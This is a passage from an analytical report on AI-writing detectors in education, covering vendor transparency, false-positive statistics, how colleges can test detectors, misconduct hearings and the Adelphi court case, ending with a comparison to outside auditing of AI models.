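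Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its software, but their title, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, suggests that they were still critical. Isley and colleagues had free access to GPTZero and still published unfavorable results. These studies show little sign that access led to favorable findings.

The more likely bias is in which studies get done. A vendor can refuse access to a team whose earlier results it disliked, and the test that team would have run is never published. Originality.ai's terms go further and forbid public comparative benchmarking, or publishing benchmark results, without the company's written consent. Jabarian and Imas, and separately Epoch AI, have published unflattering figures for Originality.ai, but under its current terms the company could try to block the next such comparison.

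## Testing a tool before buying it and keeping it testable

A college about to buy a detector has thousands of old student essays and bargaining power with the vendor, which most outside researchers lack. It can test the detector on those essays before signing, and it can refuse to sign unless the contract allows later tests. Without such tests, the college would have to rely on the vendor for information that vendors often don't disclose.

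### What customers and writers can't see

Vendors tend to be more open about AI text than about the human text they train on. When Turnitin added Arabic in August 2026, its release notes listed 18 AI models whose output the detector can recognize, from GPT-5.2 Pro to Qwen 3 Next, but did not describe the human writing in the training data. A buyer can't tell from the notes whether Turnitin trained on student essays or only on published prose, which could greatly affect the risk of false flags.

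Some thresholds are also undisclosed. According to Turnitin's current guide, *Using the AI Writing Report*, scores from 1% to 19% still appear only as an asterisk because the company's testing found more false positives in that range. The score is the share of the text that the software classifies as likely to be AI-generated, so it must also depend on a cutoff for individual passages. The guide doesn't give this cutoff, but describes the method as "complex" and refers readers to an FAQ.

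The reason for a particular score is even harder to find out. According to Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*, staff there raised two objections as Turnitin prepared to release its detector in 2023. Unlike a plagiarism match, an AI score did not link to a matching source, and neither the university nor its instructors could switch the score off. Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) confirms that no customer could, and explains that adding the option would "increase our time to market". Colorado State paused the rollout and joined other universities in asking Turnitin to suppress the feature for them. Administrators can now turn detection off.

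Even the explanations in a detector's report can be unreliable. For two years, Turnitin's reports separated plain AI text from AI text that another tool had paraphrased. In August 2026 Turnitin merged the two categories because the difference had become harder to interpret, and said that this would reduce the risk of "unwarranted academic misconduct reviews". A student may have been accused in 2025 of using a paraphrasing tool because of a distinction that Turnitin no longer makes.

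Customers often don't know which version of a detector produced a score. Epoch AI recorded the exact versions it tested because makers can update their products without notice. Its June 2026 test used Pangram 3.3.2, and by November Desai and colleagues were testing Pangram 4.1. Masrour and colleagues list three releases of Pangram 3.3 within six days in May. According to the company, the last of these could change under 3% of predictions. If 1% changed, 100 out of 10,000 essays would get a different result.

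In the October 14, 2025, entry of its update log, *AI writing detection model*, Turnitin promised better detection and a low false-positive rate (FPR) but gave no figures. Its AI writing reports looked the same after the update. Five weeks later, the University of Bristol told staff in *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) that a student's draft and final version might get different scores if the update came between them.

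The same log does record some past errors. From December 6 to 15, 2023, a bug let Turnitin score texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. The company acknowledged that those scores were probably less accurate but did not say how many it had produced. In May 2026 Pangram told customers that it had recently labeled some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human-written. Sometimes a customer finds the fault first. The University of Bristol's *[Resolved] Turnitin AI detection interruption of service* reports that the university noticed missing AI reports and that Turnitin then confirmed an error lasting from July 31 to August 5.

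Students have usually seen less of a detector's results than their instructors. An older Turnitin help page, *Why can't I see the AI writing detection report?*, says that students cannot see the reports. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* repeats this and adds that an instructor can share a PDF. Turnitin has since changed the rule, and its current guide, which covers the languages added in October 2026, says that instructors can let students open the report and see the percentage and highlighted text. Because this is still the instructor's decision, a student may not learn of a score until someone makes an accusation.

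### The case for secrecy

Vendors can argue against disclosing how a detector works because cheats could evade it and rivals could copy it. Publishers also have to decide how much to disclose about image screeners. Mike Rossner, a consultant who introduced systematic image screening at *The Journal of Cell Biology* in 2002, called on them to disclose what their software can and can't do. Some publishers were then testing products for the STM Integrity Hub, a shared platform for screening manuscripts. Rossner wanted them to release the test images and the results, with detection rates and FPRs for each kind of image and manipulation, so that editors, reviewers and readers would know what to check more closely themselves. He had recently advised on a case in which an author responded to an allegation of duplication by running the image through an algorithm, which found nothing even though the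 duplication was obvious to the eye.

A representative of the hub replied that users must know a tool's limits, but that publishers should minimize details that help fraudsters get past it. Another commenter described a neighbor who keeps an unplugged camera in his window, which works as long as burglars don't know it's unplugged. Rossner answered that he needed to know how well an algorithm works, not how it works. He added that his journal had screened images openly for years, and the rate of manipulation had hardly changed. That evidence is weaker than he suggests. Knowing about the screening didn't deter fraud, but authors who knew exactly what the screening missed might still have exploited it.

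It is reasonable for a company to keep its model secret, because a cheat with a copy could keep rewriting an essay until it passed, without limit and without leaving a record at the company. The test texts should stay private too, because anyone can train a detector on a public benchmark and make its results meaningless. Rates of missed AI text are a borderline case. Knowing that Pangram and GPTZero miss about a quarter of scientific imitations could help a cheat, but anyone with an account can find such gaps by trying.

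Knowing a detector's false-positive rate on poems written by people doesn't help anyone get an AI essay past it, and a rival can't build a detector from a table of error rates. A dated list of versions wouldn't help with either, and neither would the source and number of the test texts.

Some vendors already publish such facts. Copyscape's *Release Notes* list four dated versions of its AI detector between July and October 2025. Turnitin has issued a white paper on its model's architecture and testing, according to Charles University's *Inside the technology*. Pangram has begun to publish model cards, which Thai (2026) compares to nutrition labels in *Introducing Pangram 3.2*. The card for version 3.3 gives the FPR and the number of texts for each of twelve kinds of human writing. The FPR is 0.02% on 62,971 pieces of English academic writing and 0.49% on 12,769 poems. Pangram also warns in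 the card that bullet points, templated writing and dense mathematics are more likely to cause false flags.

Pangram's card still leaves gaps that matter to a college. It gives no rates by text length. Its 0.17% rate for machine-translated academic writing reflects one false flag in 600 texts. The zero rate for non-native English comes from 91 essays, which supports only an FPR below about 3%, and Pangram warns against trusting public benchmarks like that one as a current measure. Filling these gaps would take the company some testing but would hardly help a cheat, so fear of evasion doesn't explain a vendor's refusal to disclose its FPRs by genre, length and language.

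### Running the test

A buyer can fill many of the gaps by running its own test. It should set the rules for the test before seeing any results, because a tester who chooses them afterward can make almost any product look good.

1. Collect the institution's own essays from before 2022, safely ahead of ChatGPT. Take one per student, since errors may recur with the same writer, and leave out anything that has appeared online. If the product is Turnitin, use essays that never went through its plagiarism check where possible, because the company may have used stored student work to develop the detector.

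2. Sample by subject, length and language background. Include at least 300 essays from any group whose error rate matters in its own right, because no flags in 300 supports an FPR below 1% for that group. Leave headers and assignment questions in the files if instructors will upload them that way.

3. Write down the threshold and what counts as a flag. If an instructor could open a case over a "mixed" or "lightly AI-assisted" label, then that label on an old essay is a false flag. Epoch AI's test treated "mixed" verdicts on human text this way.

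4. Decide the highest FPR that the institution will tolerate, as Jabarian and Imas recommend, and work out the sample size from it. By the rule of three, a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 essays with no flags. Price may get in the way. Pangram 4 charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues ran it on only a sample of their old web pages and cut each input to 750 words. A college that shortens its essays should remember that it has then tested only short ones.

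5. Add texts with known AI use. One set should consist of chatbot answers to the college's own assignments, since a detector that never flags anything would pass a test on human essays alone. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, ran a test on human writing, and The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* points out that the products that did well could still miss plenty of AI text. The other set should consist of old essays that a chatbot has edited in ways the college permits. If the detector flags 64% of 200 such essays, as Pangram did with the older abstracts that Karr and colleagues had Gemini refine, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

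6. Repeat the test after each update. Turnitin updated its detector three times between August 2025 and February 2026. Keep some essays back for these later rounds, because a vendor may train on whatever it received in the first.

7. Publish the number of essays and flags in each group, with the date, threshold and version. GPTZero complains with some justice about an academic paper that tested its January 2025 model without naming the version, which readers could find only in the raw results online. Published results also let colleges combine their evidence. Ten colleges that each find no false flags in 3,000 essays, using the same version and the same rules, have together tested 30,000, enough to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

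A customer can test even Turnitin, which the large outside studies left out. Administrators have been able to export AI detection data as a spreadsheet since November 2025. Turnitin doesn't score papers submitted before it added AI detection, so the college has to submit them again, and each needs between 300 and 30,000 words of prose.

### Zero, three or thirty flags

Suppose a college tests a detector on 3,000 archived essays, each by a different student. The college expects to check 10,000 new essays a year, 9,000 written by people and 1,000 by AI. The upper limits below are at 95% confidence.

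| False flags in 3,000 essays | Measured FPR | Upper limit for the true FPR | Wrong flags a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 23 |
| 30 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 122 |

If the detector produces no false flags and also does well on the AI texts, the college can reasonably buy it and treat a flag as a reason to read the essay closely and talk to the student. At least 99% of its flags should be right if it catches 90% of the AI essays. A flag alone still doesn't justify a penalty, because up to nine honest students a year could be flagged. The test also doesn't confirm an advertised false positive rate of 1 in 24,000. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, twelve times as high, would produce no false flags on 3,000 essays about 22% of the time.

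The college shouldn't insist on a perfect result either. A detector with a true FPR of 0.02%, the rate on Pangram's card for English academic writing, would have a 45% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the 3,000 essays. Rejecting every product that produces a single false flag would therefore rule out a very good detector almost half the time.

Three false flags are acceptable if they are spread across different groups of students. The college should then expect about nine wrong flags a year and can use the detector in the same limited way. But the result would be different if 300 of the essays came from students who write in a second language and all three flags fell on those essays. If every essay were equally likely to be flagged, all three flags would fall on that group only about once in 1,000 such tests. The measured FPR for the group would be 1%, and the true rate could be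 as high as 2.6%. The college should then test more essays by these students before it lets anyone act on a flag against them.

Three flags are also too few to choose between products. If two equally good detectors make three errors between them, all three will come from the same detector a quarter of the time. A college that sees three errors from one detector and none from the other should decide on other grounds, such as price, detection rate or contract terms.

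If the product falsely flags thirty of the 3,000 essays, the college has a reason to reject it at that setting. The true FPR is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%, and the college should expect about 90 false flags a year. Turnitin's claim of under 1% is consistent with this result, but a claim of 1 in 10,000 is not, since that rate would produce an average of 0.3 false flags in 3,000 essays. If most of the thirty were on one kind of document, such as lab reports with standard phrasing, the college could exclude that kind and test again.

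It could also raise the threshold, if the vendor allows that, until few or none of the thirty remain. This would prove little, because the college would have chosen the setting to suit those essays. It would need fresh essays to measure the new FPR, and would have to check again how much AI text the detector misses. A cautious college can divide its archive at the start, using 1,500 essays to choose a threshold and 1,500 to test it. The smaller test set gives a weaker result, because no flags in 1,500 essays supports only an FPR below 0.2%.

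### Terms to demand in the contract

A test result loses its value when the vendor replaces the model, so the contract should require notice before every update. Turnitin already lists some changes in advance, but it applies them automatically, even in the middle of a term. Every report should also include a version identifier. Pangram's software returns one with each result, according to its guide for programmers, *Inference API*.

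The college should ask the vendor to keep each old version running until students can no longer appeal decisions based on its scores. Pangram advised researchers who needed an unchanging detector to stay on version 2, then shut down automated access to it on April 1, 2026. A college hearing a student's appeal that May could not have rescored her essay through automated access. Resubmitting an essay to Turnitin after an update produces a score from the new model, and that score can't show whether the old model worked as intended.

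Outside researchers need access on terms that give the vendor no say over their findings. Originality.ai's Pro subscription had no automated access, so Epoch AI uploaded its passages through the website, where two failed and had to be rescored by hand. That was manageable with about 1,000 passages but would be slow with 30,000 essays. A college could require the vendor to give automated access, at the normal price, to any researcher the college names. It should also get the right to publish its own test results in a signed agreement, which can grant that right even if the vendor's standard terms forbid publishing benchmarks.

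The college has to arrange data protection before the test, because the test sends thousands of former students' essays to a company they never dealt with. It should remove names from the essays and get a written promise that the vendor will delete them by a fixed date and not train on them. It should also check who can open the results. The sample request in Pangram's guide for programmers has the option for a public link switched on, so a technician who copies it could create public links the college didn't intend.

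For appeals, the college needs an export that preserves the score the instructor saw. Turnitin administrators have been able to download AI reports as PDFs since July 2026. A useful record would also include the software version, the threshold and the exact text processed, since a leftover header can change a label. The student should receive the same copy. Turnitin's reports show the same asterisk for a score of 2% as for 19%, so a student can't use even a full export to prove that her earlier essays scored 2% rather than 19%.

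## Acting on a flag: hearings, rejections and a court ruling

A college that has tested its detector knows roughly how many wrong flags to expect in a year, but it has to examine each case to find out which flags are wrong. In a fair procedure, someone rereads the flagged essay, looks for evidence beyond the detector's result, gives the student notice and a chance to answer, and then decides. A different person hears any appeal.

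### What each step adds

Suppose again that AI wrote 2% of the essays, and that the detector has a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The probability that AI wrote a flagged essay is then 65%.

Misconduct cases are usually decided on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the accusation must be more likely true than false. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), by a Canadian working group on AI in teaching, argues that a detector's score can't meet this standard. It cites a calculation by Bassett and colleagues with the same two error rates, in which the probability that a flagged student used AI ranges from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use it. A probability of 65% does meet the standard, though, so a university could punish students on flags alone without breaking such a rule. It would then punish about one honest student for every two who had cheated.

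Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a student used AI by how often such evidence turns up among students who did, divided by how often it turns up among those who didn't. The table below assumes that 60% of students who hand in AI text can't explain it in a conversation and 80% can't show a gradual revision history, compared with 10% of honest students in each case. Nobody measured these percentages, and a university should substitute its own.

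| What happens after the flag | Odds multiplied by | Probability that AI wrote the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 65% |
| A second detector with independent errors also flags it | 90 | 99% |
| A second detector that shares many of the first one's errors also flags it | 1.9 | 78% |
| The student can't explain the essay | 6 | 92% |
| The student can't explain it and has no gradual drafts | 48 | 99% |
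| The student explains it well | 0.44 | 45% |
| The student explains it well and has gradual drafts | 0.10 | 15% |

The third row assumes that the second detector repeats half of the first one's false flags and 95% of its correct ones. The 2023 test on TOEFL essays shows how much errors can overlap. According to Mount Royal University, the seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most, but they did so in 18. Those early detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was. Two detectors of different designs can do better, as the results on old web pages showed.

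Rereading the essay takes little effort and can catch known causes of false flags, such as a leftover assignment question or a format full of standard phrases. Judging whether the prose "sounds like AI" is less useful. Bassett and colleagues point out that formulaic sentences and lists are common in AI text because they were common in the human writing that the models learned from. An instructor who has already seen the score may therefore make the same mistake as the detector and treat their own impression as confirmation.

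The most useful evidence comes from how the student worked. Washington State University's *Academic Integrity Best Practices for Instructors* gives examples of evidence that its hearing boards accept, including a version history in which large blocks of text appear at once, references that nobody can find, and a student's inability to explain the argument. The boards look for patterns across several sources and don't expect any one item to be enough on its own. The guide also suggests comparing the essay with the student's earlier work. This can also help an honest student, because a false flag is more plausible if the student's supervised writing has the same stiff style as the flagged essay.

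### Notice, hearing and appeal

Showing a student the detector's report makes her answer to the accusation informative, though it doesn't make the accusation any more likely to be right. Once she has read the report, she can bring the drafts that are relevant to it. If nobody has shown it to her, her failure to rebut it isn't evidence against her.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, takes a similar view. According to its *Casework note*, the university has to prove the accusation. Before any meeting, the university should explain in writing what it suspects and why, and share all relevant evidence, including detector reports. It should ask about notes and drafts, consider whether a disability or a second language could explain the style, and give reasons for both the finding and the penalty.

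A conversation about the work can also go wrong. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student whom a university called to a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work, after a Turnitin flag. The university showed the student none of its evidence beforehand, didn't ask how the student had written the coursework, and then relied on the viva alone. The student said that they had forgotten the details because so much time had passed. The ombudsman upheld the complaint. If a delay raises the share of honest students who can't explain their essays from 10% to 30%, a failed conversation in the example above brings the probability to 79% instead of 92%.

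In another case, an autistic student told the university that the same software had flagged an earlier essay, and that the university had accepted at the time that the student hadn't used AI. Besides reading the score, the panel had engaged with the essay and compared it with the student's other work, but it hadn't shared some of those comparisons with the student or properly considered the student's planning notes. After the Office of the Independent Adjudicator upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

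In a third case, a detector flagged an essay that also contained fabricated references. The student said the errors came from handling a large number of sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university found misconduct without explaining why this evidence didn't persuade it. When the Office of the Independent Adjudicator questioned this, the university offered a new hearing. The student may have used AI, but it is impossible to tell from the decision.

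The Office of the Independent Adjudicator rejected one student's complaint about a finding that rested on much more than software. The student had admitted in a viva to using AI for a dissertation and had not declared it on the required form. The university also considered draft notes and the student's written and spoken replies. The ombudsman says it still receives few complaints about AI, and heavily penalized students are probably the most likely to complain, so these cases show how procedures fail but not how often.

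A slow procedure can harm even students it eventually clears. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports on a nursing student at Australian Catholic University who waited six months to be cleared. During that time her transcript said "results withheld", which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. According to internal documents, the university recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector. But emails and documents the reporter obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone.

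Careful checking takes time that universities often don't pay for. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, a report by the University of Melbourne's student newspaper, Farrago, a tutor says that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper investigation takes about two hours. At two hours each, the 990 flags on 10,000 essays in this report's earlier example would take 1,980 hours to investigate, roughly a year's work for one person. A student told Farrago about an accusation that arrived four months after the essay. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the university dropped the case the following week.

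An appeal is useful only if another person examines the evidence afresh. At Washington State University, the instructor makes the first decision, and the student has 20 days to appeal to a board of three or four people. The board makes a new decision based on documents. It can return an incomplete case to the instructor, and it reverses the original decision if the instructor then misses the deadline.

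### Washington State's reasons for cancelling

In February 2026 Washington State University canceled its contract for Turnitin's AI detection but kept the plagiarism check. The vice provost, Davis (2026), reports in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that Turnitin analyzed 148,547 assessments in the fall of 2024, so even a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 1,485 false flags. Davis also reports that from 2023 to 2025, 33% of the hearing board's AI cases ended in "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result as evidence.

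The first figure assumes that people wrote every assessment. If AI wrote 20% of them, the estimate falls only to about 1,190. A bigger weakness is that Washington State did not measure the 1% FPR. University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* cites an FPR of 0.7%, from Turnitin's own 2023 test on 800,000 papers from before 2019, and a detection rate of 84.2%. Those papers presumably came from the same archive as Turnitin's training data, so the true FPR could be higher. At 0.7%, the Washington State estimate would be 1,040, again assuming that people wrote every assessment.

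The memo also leaves out the number of assessments Turnitin flagged, so readers can't calculate from it what share of the flags were wrong. A false flag doesn't always lead to an accusation, because an instructor may look at the essay and do nothing.

The 33% is a share of the cases that students appealed to the hearing board. Students who believe they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal, so the share among all accused students may be quite different. The memo doesn't give the number of cases. A finding of "not responsible" also doesn't show that the student wrote the essay, because the board could not tell from a score alone. The figure does show that instructors kept bringing cases that could not succeed under existing university policy.

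In the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, faculty objected that the memo relied on a use that the university had already prohibited. Some instructors had used the score as a reason to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing. Faculty also asked for the data behind the memo's claim of growing student distress, and asked what would replace the tool in writing-heavy online courses. They had lost the tool mid-semester, while the university was buying more AI products and encouraging their use.

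The Senate attributed the timing to the subscription renewal date, but agreed that faculty should have had more warning. It also said that instructors generally don't rely on the detector alone. That can be true even though a third of the board's cases had no other evidence, because the board sees only a small and unusual part of what instructors do.

Instructors without a detector still suspect some students of using AI. Davis cites a study in which even expert readers wrongly identified 4% or more of human texts as AI, and notes that this is higher than Turnitin's rate. Applied to the same 148,547 assessments, 4% would give about 5,940 wrong suspicions. Instructors probably act on far fewer suspicions than that, but cancelling the software doesn't by itself protect honest students. The rule against relying on a single piece of evidence has to cover an instructor's impression too, and Davis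 says that suspicion isn't enough for a finding.

### What the Adelphi court decided

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay for a course on world civilization. He is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support program had helped him with it. Turnitin scored the essay 100%. The professor gave it a zero and reported him for using Grammarly to generate it. According to the professor, Newby said that he had used Grammarly but that AI had not fabricated the essay. In his petition, Newby says he denied using it to write the essay.

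The university's academic integrity officer found a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop or face a hold on his registration. The next day the professor emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and two days later the same officer rejected the appeal. Newby went to court in July 2025.

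New York courts give private universities broad discretion over discipline. A judge asks only whether the decision had a rational basis and whether the university substantially followed its own rules. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) found on January 28 that Adelphi had failed on both counts. The professor's email had, at a minimum, undermined the professor's own accusation, and Newby did not have an adviser of his choice, which the code of conduct promised. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but the judge found nothing in the conduct code that exempted academic integrity cases.

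The officer had also failed to consider results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. Newby's parents had run the essay through both, and each gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The same person decided the case and heard the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless. The judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record and withdraw the sanction.

The judge did not decide how accurate Turnitin is or whether Newby used AI. All four faults would have existed even if the score had been correct. The judge held that the officer should have considered the other two detectors' results, not that those results were right. How much weight they deserved depends on the detectors' error rates. If a detector misses half of all AI text and rarely flags human text, a clean result from it lowers the probability in the earlier example from 65% to about 48%.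 An accused student can also try several detectors and submit only the favorable results.

Press reports have made the ruling sound broader than it was. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit*, citing Newsday, reports that the judge found the allegations "completely false", but those words don't appear in the decision. The article also presents the case as a factual dispute over whether Newby used AI, a question the judge left open. Its practical advice that a university should let students answer an accusation and look at what they submit is sounder.

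The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it, and it depends partly on the wording of Adelphi's codes. Few students could afford a similar challenge, since Plagiarism Today puts the cost in six figures. A university that wants to avoid such a case can take the easy precautions that Adelphi omitted, such as having a different person decide the appeal.

### Universities that switched detection off, and some that kept it

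Some universities dropped Turnitin's detector because they distrusted its results. The University of Waterloo found in its own tests that the software more than once scored human writing as 100% AI-generated, though it doesn't say how many texts it tested. Australian Catholic University abandoned the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. The University of the Free State in South Africa stopped using it in 2026 but kept the similarity check. In The Citizen's *UFS scraps AI detection tools in major academic integrity shift*, a deputy vice-chancellor says universities around the world still dispute the results of such tools.

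Other universities changed their assessments. Australia's University of New England turned the detector off on February 18, 2026, because students may now use AI freely in learning tasks, and the tasks that certify their ability take place under controlled conditions. Curtin University announced in its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) that it would turn the feature off on January 1, 2026, citing trust, clarity and better assessment.

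Several of the 2026 withdrawals had little to do with errors. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania tried the detector for a semester, held 13 workshops on it and announced it would renew, but then reversed the decision on legal advice. According to the university's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026), new terms would have given Turnitin a perpetual, irrevocable license to use student papers to develop products, including AI products.

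British universities had the same worry, and some are dropping other Turnitin products as well as the detector. The University of Southampton will not renew its Turnitin contract after the 2026–27 academic year, because the company has only postponed the changes to its terms. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that Newcastle and Westminster won't renew either. University College London is phasing out Turnitin's submission and marking product over the proposed terms, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026).

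A long list of withdrawals is therefore weaker evidence about accuracy than it looks. Universities also rely on each other and on the same research. Waterloo cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 to support its claim that detectors are unreliable. Mount Royal's working group, which recommends avoiding detectors, cites the same three studies and Waterloo's decision. In one of the studies, light modifications cut Turnitin's accuracy on AI text from 50% to 7.9%, which is a serious failure for the version tested. Mount Royal also mentions a 2023 comparison of 16 detectors, with false positive rates from zero to 31%, in which Turnitin did better than most.

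The universities that kept the detector have mostly restricted how staff can use its scores. At the University of Melbourne, staff can't make an allegation based on a high score alone. They must first find other evidence, such as false references or odd file metadata, though they may talk to the student before then. This is stricter than a rule that only forbids finding a student guilty on that basis, because it also protects students from the months of waiting. In Farrago's five-minute hearing, the other evidence was inconsistent referencing, which shows how thin such evidence can be.

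Temple University requires instructors to request access and complete a short training course before using Turnitin's AI detector (*Turnitin AI Detector*, 2025). UW-Whitewater (2026) calls for several forms of evidence and a conversation or documentation. The University of Georgia allows only Turnitin's detector, and an instructor who reports a student then joins a facilitated discussion about how the student wrote the work. But its *Academic Honesty and Generative AI* still describes a detector trained on output from GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so instructors there are weighing scores with outdated information.

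### Rejected manuscripts and demoted songs

A freelance writer has none of these protections. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who submitted a sample for a book proposal and got an email from the prospective client saying that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote every word and believes the flags cost her the job. The client told NPR that she screened the sample but chose someone else for experience and fit. Both accounts may be sincere, and no record exists that could show why McGraw lost the job.

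McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose. In a May statement that NPR also quotes, the Authors Guild compared the climate around detectors to witch hunts and described writers' fear of false accusations. The Guild also warned that undetected AI work could make readers lose trust in authors and the industry.

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it temporarily closed to new ones. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't run detectors on incoming manuscripts, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He says that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation."

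This is a sensible rule for a magazine, which rejects most honest stories anyway and doesn't have to give reasons. A wrong rejection loses the writer one sale, while a public accusation can damage her reputation for years. The rule works less well if many editors use the same detector. A writer whose style it tends to flag would then lose sales repeatedly, and would have no chance to defend herself because nobody accuses her.

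Platforms can also act on a flag without removing the work. The music streaming service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, but leaves them available to listeners. A musician whose song is labeled by mistake can see the label and object. The lost recommendations are harder to notice, so a platform that demotes work should tell the uploader.

### Matching the penalty to the error rate

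The more harm a wrong decision would do, the surer the decision-maker should be. The second column of the table below gives a limit that each institution has to judge for itself. The third gives the FPR a detector would need in order to meet that limit if its flag were the only evidence, assuming a base rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90%.

| Consequence | Tolerable share of wrong decisions | FPR needed if the flag stood alone | Evidence to require |
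|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading or informal talk | 1 in 3 | 0.9% | The flag |
| Label, demotion or quiet rejection | 1 in 10 | 0.2% | A flag from a detector tested on similar material, and a person's check before any rejection |
| Workshop or rewrite, with no record | 1 in 20 | 0.1% | The flag, one independent piece of evidence and the student's answer |
| Zero or a recorded violation | 1 in 100 | 0.02% | Two independent pieces of evidence, written reasons and a separate appeal |
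| Suspension or public accusation | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002% | An admission or documents that prove the case without the flag |

At a base rate of 10%, the FPRs in the third column could be about five times as high. On genuine admissions essays, Pangram's "AI" label roughly met the requirement in the workshop row, but also counting its "mixed" label produced too many false flags even for the first row. Confirming an FPR of 0.02% would take about 15,000 genuine essays with no flags, and confirming 0.002% would take 150,000, more than most universities could collect. Where students are allowed to use AI to polish their prose, even an FPR of zero wouldn't be enough, because a detector could correctly flag AI use that was permitted.

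Newby's case belongs in the fourth row because he had a zero and a violation on file in addition to the workshop, which might seem mild by itself. According to Plagiarism Today, a second offense could have led to suspension or expulsion. A university that increases penalties for repeat offenses should count only earlier findings, not earlier flags, because the same writer can be falsely flagged more than once.

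## Deciding which AI oversight can be handed to outside firms

A university that buys a detector pays an outside firm to do part of its policing, and governments and AI companies are starting to hire outside firms to oversee AI systems. These firms can evaluate a model by testing what it can do, audit a developer by checking whether its safety controls work, or certify that a model meets a standard. They can also sell monitoring software that flags suspicious actions by an AI system in use. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month.

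Detectors are a useful comparison because their buyers have spent four years paying for judgments they can't readily check. The comparison supports independent testing, but in several respects it doesn't hold when the thing being judged is an AI model.

### The argument from detectors

The detector market suggests an argument in four steps:

1. Buyers can't easily check how good the product is.
2. Vendors publish the tests that make it look good.
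3. The errors fall on people outside the contract, so the vendor and the buyer have little reason to look for them.
4. Somebody independent therefore has to measure the product's performance.

An instructor with one flagged essay can't measure a detector's false positive rate, but a college with 3,000 old essays can. An editor can check a flagged reference in minutes. Many buyers who don't know how good their detector is could find out, at some expense.

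Vendors' flattering figures are sometimes correct and sometimes unsupported. Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a use it had never tested, while Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 matched what Visokay and colleagues found on old web pages. A buyer who sees only the two advertisements can't tell which company to believe.

Students bear the harm when a detector wrongly flags their work, but vendors also have a commercial reason to avoid such errors. Turnitin has lost customers partly over accuracy, and newer companies compete on low false positive rates. The best products now rarely flag human-written essays, so outside firms can evidently detect AI-generated text well.

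The conclusion still holds, because we know about those low rates only from outside tests. The products that outsiders test most have also faced strong competition, so we can't tell whether testing or competition improved them. Wide sales don't replace outside testing. Turnitin has many customers, but outsiders have tested it little recently, and its current error rates remain uncertain.

### When the customer wants a lenient checker

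Competition reduced false flags because universities wanted fewer of them, but a model auditor's customer may have different priorities. AI developers choose and pay many of their outside testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. That is too strong, since the US government already has a say before some models are released.

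An institution that buys a detector uses it to check other people's work, and the main worry is a false accusation. When a developer pays for an audit of its own model, the main worry is that the auditor will be too lenient, because an auditor who finds a serious fault may delay a product worth billions and lose the next contract. Competition for such clients could make auditors less strict.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

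In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone other than the audited plant pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain highly polluting plants must hire a private firm to measure their emissions each year. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

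The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

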